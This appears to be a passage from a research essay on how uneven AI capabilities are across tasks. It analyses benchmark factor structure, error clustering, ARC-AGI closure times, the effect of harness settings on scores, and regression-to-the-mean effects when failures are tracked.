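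Much of the apparent clustering may reflect model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the abilities researchers extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for the number of parameters. Kearns therefore accounts for size before looking for separate abilities. Jaggedness needs similar treatment, because a model's weak spots only become visible in the residuals, the part of its scores that remains after removing its general level.

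### How many dimensions do benchmarks have?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the scores behind its capabilities index. The first component explained about half the variance and gave similar positive weights to tests as different as PhD-level science questions and computer-aided design. The second component was borderline in a parallel analysis, and the rest were consistent with noise.

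The second component had positive weights for working in a simulated company, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio. It had negative weights for understanding video, a visual physics test and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, which is why Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". The finding partly motivated the four-skill index in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*.

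Other studies also find very few dimensions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied parallel analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. The analysis supported just one dimension, which explained 75% of the variance. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23% of the possible scores existed, so they tested different numbers of dimensions by hiding some of the known scores and trying to predict them. Predictions were best with two dimensions and got worse with more.

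Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method also works on new models. For each of 27 models, they used only data from before its release and five of its own scores to predict its other scores, with a median error of 4.8 percentage points. This is good evidence that whole-benchmark scores follow a stable pattern, but models could still have large gaps in ability. Some predictions may have been much further off than the median, and a model can score as predicted on a benchmark while failing completely at one kind of question in it.

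Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as developers' methods have diverged. He analysed models from different periods separately, using tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and writing short programs (HumanEval).

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
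| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In the last period, the second component explained about 35%. It seemed to separate models that reason at length from those that rely on what they learned in training. If this is right, models are developing more distinct strengths, and clusters of relative weakness should be getting easier to find.

The last figure is very weak evidence, though. Parallel analysis is impossible with four models and four tests. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from the middle period, one shuffled table in twenty had a first component of 64% or more, and chance would produce such a result more often with only four models. Saturation could also have lowered the correlations without the models' abilities becoming less closely related, because the differences between models become mostly noise as they approach the maximum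 score on a test.

### Weaknesses that every model shares

The ADeLe Team, who developed a rival method of measuring AI abilities, object that studies of this kind have produced different numbers of factors. One found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), another found one, and Epoch AI found two. The team blames a changing population of models and a narrow choice of tests. Factor analysis works well for people because human abilities have had much the same structure for decades and psychologists have spent a long time assembling varied tests.

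They also identify a more serious problem for anyone studying jaggedness. An ability that all models have, or that all of them lack, doesn't vary between models, so it can't appear as a factor. If the invented table had a fifth test on which all four models scored 10% and people scored 95%, neither component would change. In a real example, Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories, so an analysis of the differences between the two models would miss what may be their most important shared weakness.

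Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still be jagged, although the ADeLe Team say it is inconsistent to believe both. Those underlying abilities, or factors, describe how models differ from each other, while jaggedness describes how models compare with people. Models could differ only in their general level and still all be excellent at algebra and terrible at counting objects. For the same reason, a strong general factor is not evidence that jaggedness is transient.

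Their own method starts with 18 abilities that experts defined in advance, such as attention, metacognition and knowledge of particular sciences. A written scale sets out how much of each ability a task demands, and each model gets a profile showing how its success changes as the demands increase. The team used these profiles to predict which tasks 15 models would solve, including kinds of task they had left out of the fitting. When they compared a task of these new kinds that a model solved with one that it failed, the prediction gave the solved task the higher chance of success between 73% and 85% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. So failures tend to follow the demands of a task, but many don't fit the pattern.

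### Do individual questions fail together?

A benchmark score averages results over hundreds of questions, so it can hide a small cluster of failures. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked at how more than 4,000 open models answered individual questions on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures for the models' abilities, ranging from a single general factor to unrelated abilities for each benchmark, and preferred one with a general factor and a smaller factor for each benchmark.

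The general factor rose steadily with model size. Most of the smaller factors barely rose, but some varied strongly with how developers had trained the models. Models with a chat template, for example, scored much higher on the factor for following instructions and lower on one for informal reasoning. This suggests that some clusters of weakness depend on training decisions, and that fixing one may worsen another.

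Many pairs of questions were more closely related than even the preferred structure could explain, and these pairs often spanned different benchmarks. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well, so a benchmark's label is a poor guide to which failures occur together. Many of the 4,000 models in the sample are also modified copies of a few originals. Copies tend to inherit the same mistakes, so the sample provides much less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would.

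Some apparent clusters have nothing to do with ability. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tested whether models get questions that require the same knowledge right or wrong together. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali moved the correct answers to different letters and gave credit only if a model got a question right every time, the remaining pattern was barely significant.

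Ali also found no pattern in independent answers from the same model. This is weak evidence about lasting gaps, because if a model always gets a question wrong, its result on that question doesn't vary between attempts. The comparison between models is more informative, and it gives us reason not to treat every cluster as a missing skill.

Some evidence suggests that real skill clusters exist. *SkillEval* (2026) groups questions from different benchmarks by the skills they need. In one example, a model has to follow a sequence of book trades and keep track of who owns what. Models with both skills solved the problem 74% of the time, compared with 22% to 33% for models with only one. A single deficit could therefore cause failures on several benchmarks that seem unrelated. However, this is one illustrative problem, and it does not show how many failures have such a simple explanation.

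Failures may become less alike as models improve. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gave 12 models common-sense questions and compared which ones they failed. The weaker open models failed many of the same questions, while Claude Opus 4.7's failures overlapped least with those of the other models. Overlap was the number of questions both models failed divided by the number at least one of them failed. That ratio falls as models improve, even if their failures are random. Two models that each fail 60% of questions at random would have an overlap of about 43%, compared with about 5% for two that each fail 10%.

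Measuring only the questions both models get wrong avoids this problem and gives the opposite result. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. Better models may therefore have fewer failed questions in common, but give the same wrong answer more often when both fail.

### Systematic and random errors

A model can also fail a question once and answer it correctly on the next attempt. Such failures are a problem for anyone who needs reliability, but they are different from a skill that the model lacks. To separate the two, researchers ask the same question many times and divide the error into a systematic part (bias) and a random part (variance):

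error = bias² + variance

If each answer scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, and the model is right a fraction p of the time, this becomes:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

Suppose two models both score 80% on a test. One has an 80% chance of getting each question right. Its error of 0.20 consists of 0.04 systematic and 0.16 random error, so most of its failures would disappear if it took the majority answer from many attempts. The other, unlike the first, has definite gaps, because it always gets the same 80% of the questions right and the rest wrong. All of its error is systematic, so repeating the questions would not help.

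*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) made this division using at least 30 answers to each question. It compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on questions sorted by difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The random share of the error fell with model size on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed flat or rose, although the rise was noisy.

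The easy questions matter most for jaggedness. If larger models' remaining errors on them are increasingly systematic, those errors are more likely to be stable gaps than bad luck. But the questions came from an exam-style benchmark, and Hägele and colleagues defined "easy" by how briefly a model reasoned about them. People may find quite different questions easy.

On harder work, random errors may become the bigger obstacle. Hägele and colleagues found that the random share of error rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, including when they fixed real software. Averaging several answers cut the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. But averaging over several attempts isn't possible when the task is an action such as sending an email or deleting a file. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) predicts that as models get bigger, the variable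 part of their error in generating text will make up a growing share of the total and will be concentrated in rarer, more extreme cases.

Many models can also make the same systematic errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated the answers to 529 questions about quantities. The correlation between the errors in two answers was 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. A few questions with extreme answers inflate these correlations, but when the researchers limited the influence of those questions, the average errors of different models still had a correlation of about 0.65.

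Averaging all 15 models did not reduce their systematic errors at all, though it should have cut them by a factor of 3.9 (the square root of 15) if they had been independent. Mistakes in the answer key explained only a small part of this. Models from the same family had errors no more alike than those of other models, so the cause may be something widespread, such as similar training text or the way the questions were written.

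### Why clustering does not settle the matter

Both kinds of failure can be transient or lasting.

| | If jaggedness is transient | If jaggedness is lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Failures cluster | They share a missing ingredient, and its arrival closes many gaps at once | They share a structural deficit that better models still have |
| Failures scatter | More data and scale fill in the holes | The holes form a tail that never ends |

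When models fail tasks because they click in the wrong place, they could improve on all of those tasks once developers fix the clicking. But tasks that require a model to learn permanently from experience could stay out of reach for as long as models can't learn that way.

Gans gives the clearest account of scattered failures. His model of the pylons under a bridge rests on three assumptions:

- Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together.
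- The correct answer changes along the line as a random walk, so the answers to distant tasks can differ greatly.
- The AI knows the answers at points scattered at random with an average density λ, and makes the best possible estimate in between.

The expected squared error at a task is then:

error = (distance to the known point on the left × distance to the one on the right) ÷ distance between the two points

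The error is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two neighboring known points. For a randomly chosen task, it averages 1 ÷ (3λ), where λ is the density of known points, so doubling the density halves the average error.

Users encounter longer gaps, on average, than a list of the gaps would suggest, because longer gaps contain more tasks. On a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. If the points that separate the gaps are scattered at random, tasks fall, on average, in gaps twice as long as the average gap.

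In Gans's model, greater scale adds known points, which shortens the gaps between them. But the standard deviation of the gap lengths always equals their average, so their relative unevenness doesn't change. Gans concludes that jaggedness persists as AI models scale.

That conclusion depends on the standard of comparison. Suppose a task counts as a failure if it lies in a gap at least four times as long as the average. The share of tasks in gaps of length L or more is (1 + λL) × e^(−λL), which gives these results:

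| Density of known points | Average error (today = 100) | Tasks in gaps at least 4 times *today's* average | Tasks in gaps at least 4 times the *new* average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 100 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Doubled | 50 | 0.3% | 9.2% |
| Quadrupled | 25 | 0.0002% | 9.2% |

Scattered failures almost vanish after two doublings if we measure them against a fixed standard, such as the performance of an average person, but they never become rarer if we measure them against the model's own general level. They are therefore transient if we want to know whether AI is still worse than people at anything, but lasting if we want to know whether its abilities are even.

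Doubling the density may be very hard because real tasks differ in many ways. Putting known points twice as close together in every direction takes 2 × 2 = 4 times as many points in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. If known points are sparser in some regions than in others, the failures will cluster after all.

### Does the same weakness return?

Testing a single generation of models isn't enough to tell a structural deficit from a missing ingredient, because both produce a cluster of failures. Checking whether the same deficit reappears in later generations is more informative. If it persists through several rounds of training and a change of method, a structural cause becomes more likely. If it disappears along with the related failures, the cause was probably a missing ingredient. New clusters in each generation would fit the hypothesis that new gaps replace old ones.

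Krakauer comes closest to testing this with benchmark scores. He removed the general factor from the scores of seven models in each of two successive periods, then compared the correlations that remained. He used the same tests as before, plus GPQA.

| Pair of tests | March 2023 to March 2024 | April to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and GPQA | +0.92 | +0.13 |
| GSM8K and HumanEval | +0.41 | +0.32 |
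| MATH and HumanEval | −0.24 | +0.14 |
| HumanEval and GPQA | −0.48 | −0.54 |
| GSM8K and GPQA | −0.74 | −0.77 |

In the earlier period, models that were unusually good at competition mathematics for their general level were also unusually good at PhD-level science. That link had almost disappeared by the later period. Models that were relatively strong at school arithmetic tended to be relatively weak at PhD-level science, and this pattern hardly changed between the two periods. Krakauer concludes that the broad division between reasoning and routine execution is real, but that the finer groupings depend on which models happen to exist.

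Seven models are too few to be confident about either finding. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.13 in a sample of that size is compatible with a true value from about −0.7 to 0.8. The negative correlations are also partly a product of the method. Once each model's general level is removed, a model that is above its own average on some tests must be below it on others. With five equally weighted tests, the remaining correlations have to average about −0.25, and Krakauer's average for all 19 models was −0.24. The negative correlations are therefore poor evidence that getting better at one skill makes a model worse at another.

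The stable division may also reflect difficulty. GSM8K and HumanEval are easier than MATH and GPQA, so percentage scores on them rise first and level off while scores on the harder tests are still climbing. This could produce the same split even if models had only one underlying ability. Epoch AI reduces this problem by using log-odds instead of percentages, as do Zeng and Papailiopoulos.

Both studies found a second dimension with older Claude models at one end and advanced mathematics at the other. But their lists of top models overlap heavily, so this shows that the same generation has the same profile on different tests, not that a deficit has returned. Epoch AI has since added about 20 benchmarks to its index and now reports scores for 264 models, so it should be possible to repeat the analysis on newer models alone.

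A better test would also compare each model with people, because a deficit that all models share does not show up in the correlations between them. Researchers could fix a set of questions in advance, collect human scores, group the questions by the skill they need, and record where each generation of models falls furthest below the human level. The questions would have to stay unpublished so that developers could not train on them.

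Existing results suggest that visual perception would be the first deficit to check. It was the weakest area for the older models given the Wechsler tests and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it was the main source of errors in Kelly and colleagues' study of easy tasks. These studies used different tasks, so they don't form a trend, but the same broad weakness has kept appearing even as models improved greatly.

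Some of the clustered failures have nevertheless gone away, since Gemini now does as well at algebra in pictures as in words. That would be surprising if the models were generally unable to use visual information. They may still have a narrower weakness, perhaps in noticing what is missing from a picture or in counting objects that meet a condition. If those two skills improve together in the next generation, the models probably lacked something that both skills need. If only one improves, the failures grouped under "vision" were several separate problems.

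## How fast do newly found failures close?

A weakness that keeps returning in new generations of models probably has a structural cause, so it helps to know how long failures usually last. The best-documented cases are the three ARC-AGI tests, which use visual puzzles and games that need no specialist knowledge. AI took about five years to pass the average human score on the first test, eight months on the second and five months on the third. But these times depend on which human score is used for comparison, and they all come from one family of tests.

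### Measuring time to closure

The simplest way to measure how long a failure lasts is to count from the first public report of it to the release of the first model that reaches the stated human score.

The start and end dates are both inexact. Models may fail at something for years before anyone reports it, and a late report makes the failure seem to close faster than it did. The end date depends on how often people run the test, because the first model known to pass may not be the first that could have.

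Failures that are still open cause a bigger problem, because we know only how long they have lasted so far. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, so they draw a survival curve. For AI, the curve shows the share of failures still open at each age, counting from the first report. The median time to closure is the age at which the curve falls to 50%.

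Suppose researchers have recorded ten failures. Seven closed after 3, 5, 6, 8, 12, 15 and 24 months. The other three are still open, 9, 20 and 30 months after the first reports. The curve starts at 100% and drops whenever a failure closes:

share open after = share open before × (1 − failures closing ÷ failures under observation)

An open failure counts as under observation up to its present age. It then leaves the calculation without lowering the curve.

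| Age in months | Event | Under observation just before | Share still open after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Closes | 10 | 90% |
| 5 | Closes | 9 | 80% |
| 6 | Closes | 8 | 70% |
| 8 | Closes | 7 | 60% |
| 9 | Still open today | 6 | 60% |
| 12 | Closes | 5 | 48% |
| 15 | Closes | 4 | 36% |
| 20 | Still open today | 3 | 36% |
| 24 | Closes | 2 | 18% |
| 30 | Still open today | 1 | 18% |

At 12 months, one of the five failures under observation closes, so the share still open falls from 60% to 48% (four-fifths of 60%). This is the first time the share drops below half, so the median time to closure is 12 months.

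Dropping the three open failures gives a median of 8 months, which is a third too short. It also implies that every failure closes within two years, although according to the curve, 18% are still open at that age. Slow failures are the most likely to be open today, so dropping the open ones leaves mostly failures that closed quickly. Counting the three as closed today also makes the median too short, at 10.5 months.

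The method assumes that recently reported failures will close at the same pace as older ones did at the same age. That may be wrong if developers are getting faster or if the remaining failures are harder. There are also only ten cases, so by the usual approximation, the true share still open at 12 months could be anywhere from about 16% to 80%.

The end of the curve matters more than the median for judging whether jaggedness lasts. If 80% of failures close within a year, the median is less than a year, and it is the same whether the rest close in the third year or never. The curve should keep falling towards zero if jaggedness is transient, and level off above zero or fall very slowly if it is lasting.

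### Three ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the program that won the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles. The program searched through combinations of operations that people had written by hand.

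Language models did much worse at first. Chollet, in a statement quoted by Willison (2024), says GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7% within a $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. At the rate of improvement between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, models would have taken about 47 more years to reach 64%, the average score for a group of online workers.

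Improvements in specialised systems throughout 2024 gave some warning of the change. The best score in that year's competition rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). But a forecast based only on general-purpose language models would have missed the change.

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder puzzles. When it launched in March 2025, no system scored above 5%, according to IntuitionLabs. That December, the startup Poetiq reached 54.0% with a system built on Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

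ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games on a grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human baseline. Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026) lists four models at launch, of which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.37%. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, when the GPT-5.6 models had already reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for every developer's models. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that uses the developer's own memory features. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with an adapter in November.

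The table gives two human scores for each test, because the choice changes the closure date.

| Test | Launch | Early model scores | Human score | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | GPT-3: 0% (2020); GPT-4o: 5% (2024) | 64% (average online worker) | December 2024 (o3, 75.7%), after about 5 years |
| | | | 98% (one strong solver) | By June 2026 (Claude Fable 5, 98.5%) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 24, 2025 | Below 5% | About 53% (average tester) | December 2025 (Poetiq, 54.0%), after 8 months |
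| | | | 100% (panel) | Open after 20 months (best score 95.8%) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 25, 2026 | 0% to 0.37% | About 48% (average tester) | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra, 62.7%), after 5 months |
| | | | 100% (human baseline) | November 2026 with an adapter, after 8 months; open with the standard harness |

Some of these comparisons are rough. The online workers, for example, solved the published ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, while o3's score is for unpublished ones.

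The 100% human score for ARC-AGI-2 is misleading. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that it means at least two people solved some part of every task, out of the nine or ten who usually tried each one. No one is recorded as having solved all 120 tasks in the leaderboard set. On average, about 4.8 people solved each task, which gives the estimate of 53% or lower. ARC Prize's website has also given an average of 60%, but it is unclear for which tasks.

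If only about half of the people who try a task solve it, the task barely counts as easy for most people. ARC-AGI-2's closure is therefore better evidence about moderately difficult puzzles than about the simple failures that make jaggedness so striking. The same essay predicted that no score would ever exceed 95%, partly because some puzzles might have several valid answers. GPT-6.2 scored slightly above 95% a few months later, so few of the tasks can be impossible to answer correctly.

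#### The December 2026 competition results

The leaderboard scores come from unpublished "semi-private" tasks. Testers have to send these tasks to developers' servers, and ARC Prize acknowledges that some may leak over time as a result. The annual competition uses a separate private set that is available only to a few trusted parties. Competitors must publish their methods and run their systems without internet access, which rules out GPT and Claude.

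The best private ARC-AGI-2 score in the results of December 4, 2026 was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Yi-Chia Chen built the winning system, and three other teams also passed 85%. These scores make it unlikely that leaked tasks explain all the progress on the benchmark.

But the competitors built their systems for these puzzles, so their success is weak evidence that general-purpose models no longer have trouble with them. One entry, a model with just 76 million parameters trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. GPT-5.1, a far more capable general model, had scored 17.6% on ARC-AGI-2 a year earlier. The two scores may not cover the same tasks, but a system clearly doesn't need broad ability to do fairly well.

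### How two settings changed a score

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could settle old problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on simple games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what the company found.

The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part, so the model lost its early observations of how the game worked.

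OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in its products. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's earlier thinking available on later turns. The second, compaction, replaces a long history with a summary when space runs out. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as much text.

Some reports exaggerated the effect. Noqta describes a fivefold improvement from 7.8% to 38.3%, but the first score is for the semi-private games and the second is for the public ones. The score almost tripled on the same games.

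According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard method, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. It had good reason to be wary of custom software, because in its own tests a harness built around particular public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Noqta reports that Chollet rejects harnesses made to solve the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every user.

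That distinction favours OpenAI, since retained reasoning and compaction are general settings. ARC Prize now reports scores with and without them. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects, while the provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the adapter raises Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9% and lowers the cost of the test from about $26,000 to $19,000.

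*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article in The Next Web, correctly attributes the 37-point difference between the two scores to the harness, but the model also contributed to the 99.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with similar settings in July, although on different games. Without an adapter, Astra also scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The harness can also change which model looks best. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard version with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%. With an adapter, Astra scores 100%.

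### Did the failure belong to the model?

The test setup caused part of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. A person who forgot the reasons for every move would also struggle to learn an unfamiliar game. This part of the low score never reflected a gap in the model's abilities, so its disappearance isn't evidence that gaps close. The setup may have lowered the scores of other models too, so the very low scores at launch were weaker evidence of lasting jaggedness than they seemed.

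The rest of the failure probably came from the model. OpenAI estimates from official records that the average human tester scored 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below that even with the better settings, while GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, scored above it with the standard harness. If average human performance is the standard, the choice between these two harnesses doesn't change when the failure closed. This fits the view that uneven abilities are transient, because a newer model improved greatly without the better settings.

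The choice matters much more if closure requires matching the human baseline on every game. GPT-6.2 Astra did this with an adapter in November, but no model has done it with the standard harness. The failure therefore counts as closed after eight months if adapters are allowed, and as still open otherwise.

Someone deciding whether to give AI a job might care only about the whole system, because people use models together with software. For them, a better harness closes a gap as effectively as a better model. In an extreme example from August, NVIDIA (2026) put Claude Opus 5 inside an agent system with a permanent memory, tools and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. The system completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%, compared with the model's baseline of 30%. This was 12 days before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

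Such a fix supports the transient view more strongly if it works on many kinds of task. NVIDIA had already used the same agent to speed up code for graphics chips, and changed only the task-specific tools and scoring for the games. A harness that transfers this easily could remove weaknesses in many areas. However, NVIDIA's perfect score was on published games, so it is less convincing than one on games that nobody outside the testing process had seen.

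If people had to build a new harness for every task, unevenness would last in practice even if each gap could close. Toner expects this in offices like the one that manages Georgetown's grants. The harness that scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another is a small example.

For a survival curve, it makes sense to choose a general-purpose harness before timing begins and use it for every failure. Researchers can keep a second curve for complete systems. Switching to whichever harness gives the best score would make failures appear to close faster, while sticking with one that discards useful information would keep some open unnecessarily.

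### Failures that are not puzzles

Other failures have lasted for very different lengths of time, and few are as clearly documented. Gemini's weakness at algebra in pictures almost entirely disappeared in the 19 months between Gemini 1.5 Flash in May 2024 and Gemini 3.0 Flash in December 2025. But Galatzer-Levy and colleagues published these scores in 2026, so counting from the first public report would mean starting after the gap had largely closed.

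The test of noticing what is missing from a picture has no human scores, so nobody can tell whether Gemini has closed its gap with people. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80%, which would close the gap if people average 75%, but not if they average 95%.

The inability to store new long-term memories has lasted longer, at least 29 months, going by Hendrycks and colleagues' scores for GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and GPT-5 (released in August 2025). A survival curve should count it as lasting at least that long, even though its end date is not yet known.

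### Why ARC-AGI cannot give a general rate

The closure times of five years, eight months and five months are not three independent pieces of evidence that the next failure will last only a few weeks, because the tests are closely related. The same organisation runs all three, the first two have the same format, and the ARC Prize Foundation credits progress on both largely to models that reason before answering.

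The closure time for ARC-AGI-1 also includes years when general-purpose AI could barely attempt the puzzles, because the test came out before GPT-3. When the other tests launched, models that could reason at length were already available. Some of the apparent acceleration therefore comes from when each test was released.

People also put much more effort into the later tests. The 2020 competition had a $20,000 prize pool and 913 teams. In 2026, 8,466 teams entered the two ARC-AGI competitions, and the organisers awarded nearly $1 million. An obscure weakness with no prize or leaderboard may get no attention, so the time it takes to close could be very different.

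ARC-AGI tasks are also unusually easy to score, because a grid is either right or wrong and a game records every action and completed level. The ARC Prize Foundation says that current reasoning models can automate work when they have enough background knowledge and exact feedback. Toner would expect slower progress on tasks without such feedback, such as planning children's summers.

Even a long list of closure times from similar tests would therefore leave out many of the failures that might last. To estimate a general rate, researchers would need to record failures as people report them, across many kinds of task, and follow the obscure ones as carefully as the famous ones.

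## How much of the closing is a selection effect?

A task gets onto a list of AI failures because a model failed it, sometimes by chance. Models tend to get those chance failures right on a second try, so part of the list appears to close even if models have not improved. In the worked example below, that part is about half. Selection can't explain the rise on ARC-AGI-3 from below 1% to 62.7%, because that score covers the whole test, and rerunning the March models would have given scores near zero again.

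### Tall fathers and their sons

In 1885 Francis Galton published a study of height in families, which found that very tall fathers had tall sons, but that the sons were on average shorter than their fathers. Galton called this regression. Regression to the mean is the tendency of cases picked for an extreme result to fall closer to the average when measured again.

It is tempting to conclude that heights were converging on the average. But Friedman (1992), in *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?*, points out that the pattern also runs backwards, because the fathers of very tall sons are on average shorter than their sons. It appears whenever two measurements are imperfectly correlated. If both have the same spread and a correlation of r, then on average:

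second deviation from the mean = r × first deviation from the mean

Suppose the correlation between fathers' and sons' heights is 0.5. Fathers who are 10 cm above average have sons who average 5 cm above, and sons who are 10 cm above average have fathers who average 5 cm above. The spread of heights is the same in both generations.

For an AI model, the first measurement is the run in which it failed and the second is a later run. The failure came partly from a lack of skill and partly from chance, and only the lack of skill carries over to the later run.

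### An unchanged model that appears to improve

Suppose a researcher gives a model 1,000 easy tasks. The model solves each of 900 tasks with probability 0.98, each of another 80 with probability 0.50, and each of the remaining 20 with probability 0.02. The researcher lists every task the model fails, then runs the same model on those tasks again.

| Chance of solving each task | Tasks | Expected failures in the first run | Of these, solved in the second run |
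|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 900 | 900 × 0.02 = 18.0 | 18.0 × 0.98 = 17.6 |
| 50% | 80 | 80 × 0.50 = 40.0 | 40.0 × 0.50 = 20.0 |
| 2% | 20 | 20 × 0.98 = 19.6 | 19.6 × 0.02 = 0.4 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 77.6 | 38.0 |

The list has about 78 tasks, and the rerun "fixes" 49% of them (38.0 of 77.6). Only a quarter of the listed tasks are ones the model nearly always fails.

The model's overall score does not change. In the second run it also fails about 38 tasks that it solved the first time, but a researcher who reruns only the list never sees those failures.

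A stricter rule admits a task to the list only after several failures in a row. If it requires five, almost none of the 900 reliable tasks make the list, because the chance of failing one five times is 0.02⁵. The middle group contributes 80 × 0.5⁵ = 2.5 tasks and the hardest group contributes 20 × 0.98⁵ = 18.1, so the list has about 21. On a sixth run, the model solves 2.5 × 0.5 + 18.1 × 0.02 = 1.6 of them, or 8%.

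| Failures in a row required | Tasks on the list | Share solved in the next run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 49% |
| 2 | 40 | 27% |
| 3 | 29 | 19% |
| 5 | 21 | 8% |

Only tasks that have failed every time so far need another run, so five rounds take about 1,170 runs in total, not 5,000. However, about two of the 20 real gaps drop off the list because the model succeeds on each once by luck.

Some researchers use a much looser rule and admit a task if *any* model on a panel fails it. If five models had the success rates above and failed independently, one run each would produce a list of 184 tasks, including 86 that every model solves 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues chose their starting prompts in a similar way but then ran the tasks repeatedly, which helps separate consistent failures from unlucky ones.

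Anyone who tracks failures therefore needs to know how many of them the *original* model would solve on a second try. Without that figure, we can't tell whether a new model that solves half of last year's failures is any better than the original.

### Luck that repeated runs do not reveal

Some tests make a model choose its most likely answer every time, so five failures in a row are the same failure counted five times. A slightly different model may still get the task right for reasons unrelated to skill. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that models fine-tuned with different random seeds, which determine arbitrary details of training, can behave differently. This may be one reason updated models fail tests their predecessors passed.

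In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), for example, researchers trained a small model on exercises it had proposed itself, and after one round it seemed to do better on an exam. They then drew up a new exam of 2,340 questions, chosen without using the original model's answers. The original model got 8.3% right and the newly trained one got 8.7%, a difference well within what chance could produce.

On the questions that the original model had missed, the score rose by 3.8 percentage points. On those it had got right, the score fell by 37.1 points. As it had missed about 92% of the questions, the two changes almost cancel out:

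0.917 × 3.8 − 0.083 × 37.1 ≈ 0.4 points

Anyone who looked only at the old failures would have seen apparent progress. Repeated runs would not have exposed the problem, because the original model gave exactly the same results both times the researchers ran it. Further training did help, raising the score to 16.7% after the third round.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar pattern between generations of small models, using 2,000 exam questions and ten runs per question. Llama 3.1 scored only 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall. The comparison set aside questions that both models always got right or always got wrong. Of the rest, Llama 3 got 454 right at most 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 did better on 163 of these, by more than the noise between runs could explain, and worse on none. Llama 3 got another 187 right at least 80% of the time, and Llama 3.1 did worse on 105 of these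 and better on none.

Regression to the mean does not explain everything Cacioli found. Llama lost ground in physics, while the Qwen models in the same study lost ground in law. Regression alone would not produce losses in a different subject for each model family.

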